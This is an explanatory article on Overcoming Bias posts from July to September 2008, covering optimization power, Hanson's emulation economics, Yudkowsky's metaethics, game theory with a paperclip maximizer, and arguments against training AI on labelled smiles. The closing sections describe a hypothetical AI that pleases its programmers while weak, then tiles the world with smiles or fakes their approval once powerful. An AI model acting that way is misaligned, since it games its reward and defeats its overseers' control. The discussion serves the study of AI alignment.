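# Overcoming Bias, July to September 2008: Metaethics, Friendly AI and Coming of Age

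## The blog in mid-2008 and its authors' two accounts of machine intelligence

Overcoming Bias was a group blog, started in November 2006, about systematic mistakes in human thinking and how people might correct for them. A few dozen people wrote for it, according to its *About* page, but most posts came from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Readers knew the site as the blog of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. One reader, nameandnature (2008), described its purpose that October as self-help and social change. Programmers and AI researchers also commented on posts, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a sister site, Less Wrong, which still hosts his posts.

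Yudkowsky wanted to build Friendly AI, his name for a powerful AI whose goals lead it to do what is good by humane standards. He had in mind a superintelligence, far more capable than any human at most kinds of problem. It would tend to bring about whatever its goals favoured, so its builders would need to know what they meant by "good" before they switched it on. What "good" means is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true.

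Yudkowsky wrote mostly about metaethics in July 2008, from "Created Already In Motion" on the 1st to "The Meaning of Right" on the 29th, where he stated his theory. In August he turned to proposals for safe AI that he thought too simple. "Magical Categories" (24 August) is about teaching an AI by labelled examples, and "Dreams of Friendliness" (31 August) is about the Oracle AI, a superintelligence that only answers questions. "The True Prisoner's Dilemma" followed on 3 September and "Optimization" on the 13th. Between 15 September ("My Childhood Death Spiral") and 30 September ("The Magnitude of His Own Folly"), he described his early AI plans and why he gave them up. Some copies of these posts are dated one day off because of time zones.

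The paperclip maximizer, an imaginary mind that wants only as many paperclips as possible, appears throughout this literature. It reasons soundly and can learn physics, bargain, design factories and foresee that people will try to stop it. It uses all these abilities to make paperclips, and would use the atoms in human bodies for the same purpose without bearing anyone ill will. The example shows that great ability and alien goals could go together, but not how likely engineers are to build such a mind by accident. Most of the August posts bear on that likelihood.

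### Optimization as a quantity

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, tried to quantify the loose idea of a mind "steering the future". His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost every arrangement of those atoms yields no vehicle at all, and most of the arrangements that do run would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. A few would suit the driver better, so the car is not optimal, but it is optimized, because its designers found one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that serve a driver at least this well.

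The calculation needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, a ranking of possible outcomes from worst to best by some mind or process. The other is a measure, a rule for how much weight each outcome carries; with a finite list of outcomes, the simplest rule is to count them. Take the outcome that actually came about, add up the weight of every outcome that ranks at least as high, divide by the weight of all outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

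optimization power = −log₂ (weight of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ weight of all outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and a process reaches the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, which is 4/1,024, or 1/256, of the total, so the process has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Reaching the best outcome would have taken 10 bits, and reaching the worst would have taken none. Twenty bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

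The answer depends heavily on the measure. The outcomes could be resting places for a ball on uneven ground, where an untouched ball ends up in one of the best four places half the time. Or an observer could see no point in distinguishing the 1,020 worse outcomes and sort them into 16 kinds. The achievement is the same in every row below.

| Choice of measure | Share at least as good | Optimization power |
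|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 outcomes weigh the same | 4/1,024 | 8 bits |
| The best four carry half the weight | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| The best four stay separate, the rest form 16 kinds, all 20 weigh the same | 4/20 | 2.3 bits |

Six weeks later, Yudkowsky (2008) restated the idea more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power* and narrowed the choice, saying that the measure should describe how probable each outcome would be if no optimizer were at work. That rules out some arbitrary choices, but somebody still has to decide what the world without the optimizer looks like. For the Corolla, it could be a random jumble of atoms or a random assembly of finished car parts, and the two give very different numbers. Yudkowsky wrote that something similar happens in everyday judgement. People start counting from what they themselves find obvious, so a machine that falls short of that seems to them to have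 no intelligence, even when it does far better than chance.

A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. To judge a gamble or a plan, *Optimization* calls for using a utility function to give each outcome a numerical value, then counting the possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as that of the option being judged.

The concept lets people predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, cannot foresee its moves, or they would play as well as it does. But they can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky thought a discussion of dangerous AI needed only this concept, because a machine can kill people whether or not it is "really" intelligent, and a machine with little power to steer events can do neither much harm nor much good.

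Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimization power. He had heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing speed and sensory bandwidth, and he objected that this counts the resources a system uses as an achievement. He suggested dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it uses, which makes intelligence *efficient* optimization. By that standard natural selection is stupid, because it used up a planet's worth of organisms over billions of years, even though it built butterflies and human engineers cannot. A commenter complained that on this view a man who loses his limbs immediately becomes less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that the man loses power, and that if he can still shape the world as he wants without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

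Hanson's comment on the post was about the preference ordering. He wrote that without a narrow enough prior (the probabilities someone holds before seeing the evidence) on what preferences a system might have, any behaviour can be seen as optimizing for some preferences. A rock that lies still is a perfect optimizer if it prefers to lie still. Hanson added that this seems to cause little trouble in practice, and Yudkowsky tried to explain why. He argued that calling something an optimizer is useful only when beliefs about its preferences help to predict what it does next. Most things that people usefully describe this way keep the same preferences long enough to be observed several times, and things of one kind, such as human beings, tend to want similar things.

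For example, flipping a coin 30 times produces some particular string of heads and tails. One could suppose that a hidden mind wanted exactly that string and exerted 30 bits to get it. But specifying that string also takes 30 bits, so the hypothesis saves nothing. It would start to save bits if the next 30 flips gave the same string. This argument works for the rock and the coin, but it helps less with a single act by an unfamiliar kind of mind, where there is no past behaviour to learn from and no reason to expect human-like wants. A new superintelligence might be such a case.

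A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a related weakness. Yudkowsky had written that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer, but the reader pointed out that this need not follow. If every optimizer that could be present is known to exert at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. A correct inference has to compare the probability of the actual event with and without an optimizer, and the bit count supplies only part of that comparison.

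Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, objected that if the measure ignores time, resources and the number of options examined, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. In the example above, a program that inspects all 1,024 outcomes and picks the top one scores the full 10 bits without any cleverness. Yudkowsky's division by resources is meant to deal with this, but he never specified the division, and the obvious version, bits per outcome inspected, gives the wrong ranking. Exhaustive search scores about 0.01 bits per inspection, and a shrewd search that finds the fourth-best outcome after ten inspections scores 0.8. But a single blind guess gets about 1.4 bits on average from one inspection, so it ranks as the most intelligent of the three. The slogan survives this, since the shrewd search is clearly the clever one, but it still lacks a formula that ranks that search first.

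Legg raised a more fundamental objection, that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. He wrote that a tiny target in a gigantic space is easy to find if the ground slopes smoothly towards it, and that misleading slopes can make even a larger target in a smaller space nearly impossible to find. Another commenter suggested converting the hard space into an easy one before comparing them. Legg replied that anyone who can do this, for instance by listing all the options in order of merit, has already solved the problem. When a reader raised much the same point in October, Yudkowsky largely conceded it. He said that he was measuring the size of the target, and that difficulty depends on who is searching, since a problem that stumps one mind can be trivial to another.

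According to both posts, nobody can calculate the quantity exactly for most real problems, and Yudkowsky offered it as an ideal to approximate. Efforts to make it precise have continued without producing an agreed definition. Later posts that link back to *Measuring Optimization Power* include "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers" (2018), "Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals" (2023) and "Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame" (2024). The bottle cap is a good test case because it counts as an optimizer under the bare formula, since it keeps the water in one of the few places where its owner wants it, yet nobody takes a bottle cap for a mind. The idea has lasted well as a way of thinking about powerful AI but has not caught on as a unit of measurement.

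### Hanson's economics of brain emulation

Hanson approached machine intelligence through the labour market. He wrote about brain emulations (his short word is "em"), which are working software copies of particular human brains. Hanson (1994) had already argued in *If Uploads Come First* that such copies would multiply quickly, that wages would fall and that total wealth would rise. His fullest statement of 2008 was *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June, where he used the terms "emulations" and "robots". His blog post *Emulations Go Foom* followed on 22 November 2008 and his conference paper *Economics of brain emulation* in December. He wrote little on the subject from July to September, so the June article is the best guide to what he thought then.

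Hanson doubted that anyone would soon work out a theory of intelligence, and thought the best chance of building human-level machines within a century was to copy a brain without understanding it. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, model how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the combined model on a computer. If the scan and the models were good enough, the simulation would behave like the original person. He expected fast enough computers and scanners within a few decades, but thought the neuron models might take longer.

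The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the next copy millions, and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. Training would also get cheaper, because an employer would train a few emulations intensively and copy the best one as often as needed. Cheaper labour would matter more than cheaper steel or energy, because about two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Skilled human labour is always scarce, but with emulations, factories could produce it.

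To work out what happens to human wages, Hanson pictured tasks as a landscape, with those that people do best on high ground and those that machines do best under water. The water rises as machines improve. Workers whose tasks are flooded lose income, as stable hands did when the car arrived. Other workers may gain, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Mass production of cars, for example, raised the pay of car designers. Hanson judged that the gains had outweighed the losses up to 2008. Emulations could reverse that, because they would be about as good as people at nearly everything. The landscape would then have a wide plateau just above the water, and a small further fall in the price of machines would flood most of it at once.

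If machines leave some jobs to humans, say because rich people like to have human servants and entertainers, wages for those jobs could rise. If machines take over every job, most people could no longer live on what they earn. Hanson did not expect them to starve, since the wealth of people who own land and machine-making firms would grow about as fast as the economy, and a small part of it could keep everyone in comfort. He said little about whether everyone would get a share, which is a political question.

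Growth speeds up for several reasons that reinforce each other. A factory can build a machine worker far faster than parents and schools can raise a human one, which by itself might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so once most workers are computers, the cost of a worker falls at that faster rate too. A bigger economy with more computers also devotes more effort to improving them.

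Hanson estimated the size of the jump from history. By his figures, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering and about every 900 years under farming, and world output has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Each change multiplied the growth rate by somewhere between 60 and 250. He wrote that another such change would have the economy doubling every week to every month. His own numbers give a doubling time of about three weeks to three months (15 years divided by 250 and by 60), which is slower but nearly as startling. The evidence is thin, since it consists of two transitions, one of them prehistoric, and Hanson granted that nobody should confidently expect the pattern to hold. He also wrote on the blog that June that the printed opening was bolder than his last draft, in which the coming change "may" happen and would be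 "just as dramatic" as the earlier ones, not more so.

As of December 2026 no one has emulated a human brain, and the AI systems in wide use are neural networks trained on data rather than copies of a particular person's brain. Hanson later allowed for this. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by a reader who sides with Yudkowsky, he expects an economy dominated by AI, perhaps as emulations and perhaps "in more alien forms". Much of the 2008 argument still applies, since a trained network is as easy to copy as an emulation, and Hanson had said that fast growth needs only machines that do most important mental tasks as well as people. The flooded plateau fits less well because it depends on machines with strengths and weaknesses like a human's. A system with different ones would take over some jobs long before others.

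The origin of the machines matters even more to how dangerous they would be. Hanson thought war between humans and robots possible but unlikely so long as the robots were well integrated into the economy, because people who trade and live together seldom fight along lines such as height or handedness. That is easier to believe of copied humans than of a paperclip maximizer. Hanson's account has billions of minds with recognisably human wants, constrained by prices, laws and one another. Yudkowsky's has a single process that ranks outcomes, and if the process is powerful enough, almost everything depends on the ranking. That autumn Hanson used "unfriendly" to mean that one competitor dominates the rest. In an exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky objected that he meant the word to describe final values and behaviour, so a mind stronger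 than all its rivals could be perfectly Friendly.

From November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog over whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, which they called "foom". Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to build tools for building better tools and invented the computer mouse, but never came close to taking over anything. Yudkowsky held that too little of the gain from Engelbart's tools went into further improvement, and that human brains, which did take over, were the better precedent.

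## What "right" means, and how to deal with a mind that does not share it

Yudkowsky's theory of moral words starts from a psychological question. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how a human brain comes to label things "right", hoping the answer would make it easier to say what really is right.

### The theory, step by step

His first premise is that value flows backward from outcomes to the acts that cause them. Suppose a train is heading toward a child strapped to the tracks, and a switch will stop it. If it is right to flip the switch, it is also right, other things being equal, to pull a string that flips the switch, and to press a button that pulls the string. Yudkowsky thought this also held for duty-based moralities, since anyone with a duty to save the child has a duty to press the button. A reader asked about a case where the only way to press the button is to shoot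 someone who will fall on it. Yudkowsky answered that wrongness flows backward from the shooting and outweighs the rightness. The reader doubted that people who study ethics would accept adding up right and wrong in this way.

The second premise is that the chain of reasons has to end somewhere. If the child should live because she might grow up to be a trading partner or a great scientist, someone can ask why that matters. A general rule that children should live raises the question of where the rule came from, and even an endless chain of good consequences would leave people asking why that chain and not another. So people must value some things for their own sake. They also can't start reasoning about morality without any standards. Even a person who claims to know nothing about morality will refuse to accept "do whatever Emperor Ming says" as the whole of it, and needs some standard to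 refuse.

Yudkowsky illustrated how a physical brain could contain such a standard by describing a simple machine for saving children. It works forward from its available actions and labels every situation it can reach. It also works backward from situations in which the child lives and labels everything that leads to them. Where the two sets of labels meet, the machine has a plan, which it carries out. The backward label plays the role that "should" plays in a person. Whether an action leads to the child living is a matter of fact, even though no physical mark in the world corresponds to the label. Similarly, 17 apples divided by five leave a remainder of 2, and anyone who says it is 3 is wrong, even though the remainder isn't an extra ingredient in the apples.

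For the machine, "should" stands for "leads to the child living", but for a human being, according to the third premise, it stands for an enormous computation. That computation covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice has been done, and much else. Nobody can write it all down, any more than they could list the neurons they are using. Yudkowsky also included in the computation the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them. This leaves room for moral error, because someone's present values only approximate what they would think after hearing everything.

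Hanson asked in the comments what it means to be "swayed". If it means being moved to act, then morality is what people would want if they had thought everything through. If it means only agreeing that an act is "moral", that word still needs explaining. The first reading fits the post better, though Yudkowsky acknowledged that something other than morality can control what a person does.

The last premise is that this computation is a one-place function, meaning that its only input is the thing being judged. "Sexy" can be a two-place function, whose inputs are an admirer and the person admired, so its result depends on the admirer. It can also be a one-place function that applies one particular taste, whoever is looking. Yudkowsky used "right" in this one-place sense.

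Suppose someone slips Yudkowsky a pill that makes him want to kill people. A two-place function would take the drugged Yudkowsky as its judge and return "right" for killing. The one-place function takes only the situation as input, including the fact that people are dead, so it still returns "wrong". He might actually kill people, but something other than morality would be controlling him. This matches how people ordinarily talk about morality, since they don't think a murderer's approval excuses the murder. The distinction also matters for Friendly AI, because a machine built to give people whatever they want at the time could succeed by changing what they want.

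None of this makes intuitions infallible. Yudkowsky's example is a man who finds interracial marriage disgusting and offers the disgust as a moral intuition. No general rule requires people to obey their intuitions, and the man still has to answer the argument that a marriage between consenting adults hurts nobody.

Yudkowsky also had to answer G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who argued in 1903 that "good" cannot be defined in other terms. Moore thought that, whatever the definition, one can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. So one can ask why the thing that Yudkowsky's function picks out is good. Yudkowsky replied that "good" and "that function" are two names for the same computation, and that the question seems open only because nobody can see the whole computation. Written out in full, the question would be why A equals A. Asking why happiness is good is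 more like asking why 4 = 4, which needs no explanation, than asking why 2 + 2 = 4, which does, because happiness is already on the list.

This reasonably explains how a question can feel open when its answer is fixed. For example, people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O. But the reply works only if the person asking and the person answering have the same function in their heads, and a commenter immediately objected that they might not.

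### A mind with a different function

Yudkowsky imagined such a case in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a fable about a species that cares only about piling pebbles into correct heaps. The pebble sorters cannot say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that it must contain a prime number of pebbles. A great leader approved heaps of 91, and his people took centuries to see the mistake (91 is 7 × 13). Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, the factors of 1,957. Some pebble sorters are relativists, who say that opinions about heaps are just fashion.

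The pebble sorters are about to build AI. Most of them see no danger, because they think any mind clever enough to be a threat would see that a heap of 8 is incorrect. A clever enough AI would work out which heaps its makers wanted, but it would not necessarily want those heaps itself. Human readers are well placed to see this, since they can recognise small primes at a glance and have no urge to pile up pebbles.

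In *No License To Be Human*, Yudkowsky (2008) denied that humans and pebble sorters disagree about what is right, because only the humans are talking about what is right. The pebble sorters are talking about prime numbers, and a person who kicks over a heap of three pebbles is not disputing that 3 is prime.

In his August posts on Löb's theorem, beginning with *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008), he also warned about trusting one's own judgement. A formal system strong enough for arithmetic becomes inconsistent if it asserts that everything it proves is true, although a stronger system can assert this about the first and remain consistent. By analogy, he thought people should accept a moral conclusion because of the particular reasons for it, and never because they reached it themselves.

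### Relativism, disagreement and convergence

Many readers saw this as relativism. If humans follow one function and pebble sorters another, and no argument can make them agree, then what is right seems to depend on who is asking. Some suggested that Yudkowsky should write "h-right" for the human version. He refused, because the label implies that acts are right because humans approve of them. In his view, saving a life is right because someone lives, and it would still be right if humans stopped caring. He held that what is right is the same on every planet, even if the number of creatures who care about it differs.

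A commenter on *No License To Be Human* who agreed with most of this told Yudkowsky that he was still a relativist in the usual sense of the word. Most people expect morality to rest on arguments that would persuade any rational being, and Yudkowsky thought no such arguments exist. The two hardly differed about the facts. In Yudkowsky's theory, the speaker's values settle what "right" means, but once that meaning is settled, the truth of a moral claim does not depend on the speaker.

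The philosopher Richard Chappell later classified the view as metasemantic subjectivism, which is subjectivism about how moral words get their meanings and not about which acts are right. On his reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are things in the world, such as happiness and survival. It has that meaning because the speaker, suitably idealised, desires them. The pill case relies on rigid designation, which means that a word keeps its reference even when the speaker describes a world where they would have used it differently. Many readers of Less Wrong thought Chappell's summary accurate, though Yudkowsky did not explicitly endorse it. Chappell himself rejected the theory, partly because it would let people know without investigation that their own deepest values are right.

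Chappell had raised another problem in 2008. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that people argue about capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and eating meat, both within and between societies. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob means that his function forbids it and Sally means that hers does not, both could be telling the truth, like two people in one room who say "I'm cold" and "I'm not". But Bob and Sally plainly contradict each other, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky must be analysing something other than morality.

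Yudkowsky answered on 10 August that Bob has only a rough idea of what his own function forbids and may be mistaken about it, as may Sally. If both functions, fully worked out, give the same verdict on abortion, then either Bob or Sally is wrong, and argument might show which. Yudkowsky thought it an extreme step to tell another human being "we have nothing to argue about, we are only different optimization processes", and one fit for paperclip maximizers. Even a psychopath would share a moral frame with other people if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that cured him.

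That answer depends on the assumption that people's functions agree, and critics complained that he had asserted this without arguing for it. He did give some grounds for hope. Humans share an evolved psychology, and they all use intuitions about symmetry and simplicity when they argue. If three people find a pie, all of them will think of taking a third each. But abortion is a much harder case, and he offered no evidence that people would end up agreeing about it. One commenter asked whether humans are built to agree after enough discussion, or only to expect that they will.

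The doubt applies even to a single person, because the order in which someone hears arguments might affect what they conclude. Suppose a woman hears a powerful case for treating strangers and relatives alike, and from then on finds appeals to family loyalty weak. If she had heard the appeals to loyalty first, she might have dismissed the case for impartiality. If so, there is no single view she would reach after hearing all the arguments.

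Yudkowsky replied that he had never said that extrapolating human morality gives a single outcome. Under his plan for Friendly AI, which he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the machine would act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, and would keep options open elsewhere. That is a sensible precaution for a machine, but it doesn't fix the theory of meaning, under which "right" refers to nothing definite when the extrapolation has no single result. People still use the word in those cases and seem to understand one another. I think most readers would agree that this is the most serious of the three objections, because the answer to Chappell's puzzle about Bob and Sally depends on it.

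### A Prisoner's Dilemma with a paperclip maximizer

No moral argument would move a paperclip maximizer, but people might still have reason to cooperate with one. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the well-known game theory puzzle to ask when they would.

In the usual story, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and each faces a year in prison. A prisoner who testifies against the other (defects) takes a year off his own sentence and adds two to his accomplice's. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve two years. If both had stayed silent (cooperated), each would have served only one.

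Yudkowsky called this story fake because it asks people to pretend they are entirely selfish. Most people would feel bad about sending a friend to prison for three years, so they don't really prefer betraying a silent partner to staying silent together. A commenter worked out how much difference caring about the other player makes in a game for money. If each player values the other's winnings half as much as their own, a $10 gain for the defector and a $5 loss for the victim feel to them like the textbook 5 and 0. If they value both sums equally, they always want the same outcome and the dilemma disappears.

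So he replaced the accomplice with something nobody would sympathize with. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. They can get it only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which wants the substance for making paperclips. The two sides have never met before and never will again. Each has one chance to grab extra substance S, but doing so destroys some of it. The maximizer feels neither pleasure nor pain, so it cannot feel betrayed.

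| Humanity | Paperclip maximizer | Human lives saved | Paperclips gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 billion | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 billion | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 3 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 billion | 1 |

Humanity saves a billion more people by defecting, whatever the maximizer does, and here defecting even seems like the decent thing to do. But the maximizer also gets one more paperclip by defecting, whatever humanity does. If both follow this reasoning, a billion people die who would have been saved if both had cooperated.

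Hanson objected that the numbers in a payoff table are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate. He wrote that most textbooks and lecturers say so, but students mishear it anyway. Yudkowsky replied that this was his complaint, and that telling students what the numbers mean does little good while the example is about years in prison or dollars. Hanson agreed that the new example made the point more clearly, but said he would still start beginners on the simpler one.

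Several readers took the post as an argument for defecting. Yudkowsky remarked in the comments: "I didn't say I would defect."

### When to cooperate

In his sequel the next day, the two sides play exactly 100 rounds, with payoffs now in millions of lives. Neither side can punish a defection in round 100, so two classical game theorists would both defect there. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they would defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Humanity would save 100 million people, compared with 200 million if both sides always cooperated.

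Yudkowsky aimed the sequel at readers who had accepted defection in a single round but not in a hundred rounds in a row. They answered that these positions were consistent, because over many rounds even a small chance that the other side will return cooperation makes it worth trying, while a single round gives no opportunity for this. He asked them to suppose instead that both players were superintelligences and that neither thought the other might be stupid.

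Yudkowsky's own rule for both games drew on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an extremely accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects a person to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. Yudkowsky would cooperate with the maximizer if he thought it would take only the closed box if he were the predictor. Such a machine would cooperate so that he would foresee this and cooperate too.

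The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) had also been uneasy with the standard argument, and had asked twenty friends by letter how they would play a single round. He thought that players who reason alike should expect to choose alike, and should therefore cooperate. Yudkowsky developed a similar idea into timeless decision theory, which he discussed on Less Wrong in 2009. An agent that follows this theory chooses as if it were determining the result of a calculation everywhere the calculation is run. Two copies of the same program must get the same result, so they either both cooperate or both defect, and they do better if both cooperate.

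The match need not be perfect. Suppose the maximizer's choice matches humanity's with probability *p*, whichever choice humanity makes. Cooperating then saves 2*p* billion people on average, and defecting saves *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*, billion. Cooperating saves more people on average only if *p* is above three-quarters.

Programs that can read each other's code have a firmer basis for cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. (A program can know its own source code, but writing one that does is tricky, as *Prisoners Dilemma*, the notes for a talk based on Bárász's teaching, explains.) Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.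 This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. The programs can prove that this is so, so by the theorem they can prove the statement itself, and both cooperate. The two FairBots needn't have identical code, and a program that always defects cannot exploit them.

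Causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it causes, are not persuaded by timeless decision theory. In the story of substance S, humanity's choice has no effect on the maximizer's, so defecting saves an extra billion people whatever the maximizer does. Causal decision theorists can agree that being known as a cooperator is useful and still deny that cooperating is rational when they have to choose. Writers on Less Wrong were still disputing functional decision theory, the successor to timeless decision theory, in June 2026.

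Other critics accept the argument for copies but doubt that it extends to aliens. A commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* saw no reason why powerful optimizers in general should mirror each other's choices in a single round, and thought this would require many more conditions. FairBot's rule supports this doubt. FairBot defects whenever it cannot find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and the humans in Yudkowsky's story cannot prove that the maximizer will cooperate, because they have never met it or seen its code.

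## Why labelled examples and question-answering do not make an AI Friendly

If a clever machine will not pick up human values by itself, its builders have to put them in. In late August 2008, Yudkowsky discussed two popular ideas for making this easy: teaching the machine from examples, and letting it only answer questions.

### Teaching a machine what a smile is

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a proposal of the first kind in 2001. Engineers would train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the more powerful machines had been doing. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argued that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized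 smiley faces.

He began by counting the possible concepts. An image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, and if each is either black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" classifies each image as yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

Much smaller images of only four pixels can take 16 forms, and there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort these into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels ten of the images, the other six can still go either way, so 64 concepts fit the labels. For any unlabelled image, 32 of those concepts count it as a smile and 32 do not, so the labels alone give no guidance about it.

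When several generalisations fit a learner's examples equally well, its inductive bias determines which one it prefers. A learner with no bias would need a label for every possible image. Human children face the same problem, yet they learn what a smile is from a modest number of examples. A machine might too, but a perfect score on the examples doesn't guarantee it, so builders need to know something about the machine's bias.

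In Yudkowsky's example, a teacher trains a machine on 11 items, labelling three smiles as positive and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative. The machine later becomes a superintelligence and encounters things that were not in its training.

| Item | Teacher's label | What the teacher meant | Another rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | No | No | No |
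| A new smile | None | Yes | Yes |
| New frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | None | No | No |
| Molecular smiley faces | None | No | Yes |

People see at once that the last row should be "no". Yudkowsky thought this was because they know what they want the machine to do. Someone sorting paintings would probably say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. The boundary of the concept depends on the sorter's values, and some of those values matter only when a new kind of case turns up. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. Photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody there was on life support and so the considerations relevant to her case had no influence on the labels.

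Yudkowsky called simple words such as "good" "magical categories" when people expect them to supply everything an AI needs. He compared this expectation to hoping a network could learn chess from lists of winning and losing moves. The comparison has aged badly, since DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess in 2017 from the results of games against itself, though it also searched through possible future moves.

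### The tank story

He illustrated the danger with a story that he had heard in several versions but never traced to a source. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then classified the other half perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

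In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected versions of the story going back to 1992 and concluded that it probably never happened. The tellers disagree about whose tanks they were, whether the clue was clouds, shadows or film development, and how anyone found out. In a real project at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a classifier for tanks in aerial photographs. It worked well enough that the Army made the final reports secret. An early report describes a processing step that removed overall brightness, which would have prevented the mistake in the story.

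The computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he was the source of the story. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk on a tank-detecting network and suggested from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks the talk was probably about Kanal and Randall's work, and that people who retold the story presented Fredkin's suggestion as a finding.

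Networks sometimes learn the wrong feature, though Gwern thinks large and varied image collections have made this error less likely. More varied photographs would fix the tank classifier but would help the smile detector less, because its builders cannot collect examples of things nobody has thought of yet.

### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard answered the smiley-face argument in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that contained it. In his email *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's and that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor version of his idea. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the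 galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling human smiles from molecular smileys is trivial, since the pixels differ. The important question is whether the machine puts both in the same category. If the Army had wanted a cloud detector and the same photographs had produced a tank detector, people would have called that network stupid too. More computing power would not have revealed which detector they wanted. In an earlier email, Yudkowsky had argued that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for liking them. By the time it can make them, its makers' frowns count for little compared with a galaxy full of tiny smiles.

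Hibbard accepted that the issue was classification, but he thought the problem could be solved. He argued that people agree on most classifications and could not understand one another otherwise. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if agreement with people reinforced its learning. Some cases would remain ambiguous, but hardly anyone would call a molecular smiley a human being.

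This is a good answer to the arithmetic because it identifies a source of information about new cases, but it depends on the machine getting its reinforcement from real human agreement. In Hibbard's 2004 revised design, one part of the machine learns to recognise humans and their happiness, guided by the agreement of whoever it currently recognises as human. Another part learns to produce the happiness that the first part recognises. The machine therefore decides whose agreement counts. Yudkowsky objected that it might mass-produce objects that it classed as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

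The two men were partly arguing about different claims. One is that an AI would fail to learn the concept its makers had in mind, and the other is that it could learn the concept and still not pursue what they meant. Most of *Magical Categories* is about the first claim, but near the end Yudkowsky supposed that Hibbard had taught an AI exactly which human expressions are smiles. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire human faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. It would understand correctly what a smile is, but its makers had cared about smiles only as a sign of something else.

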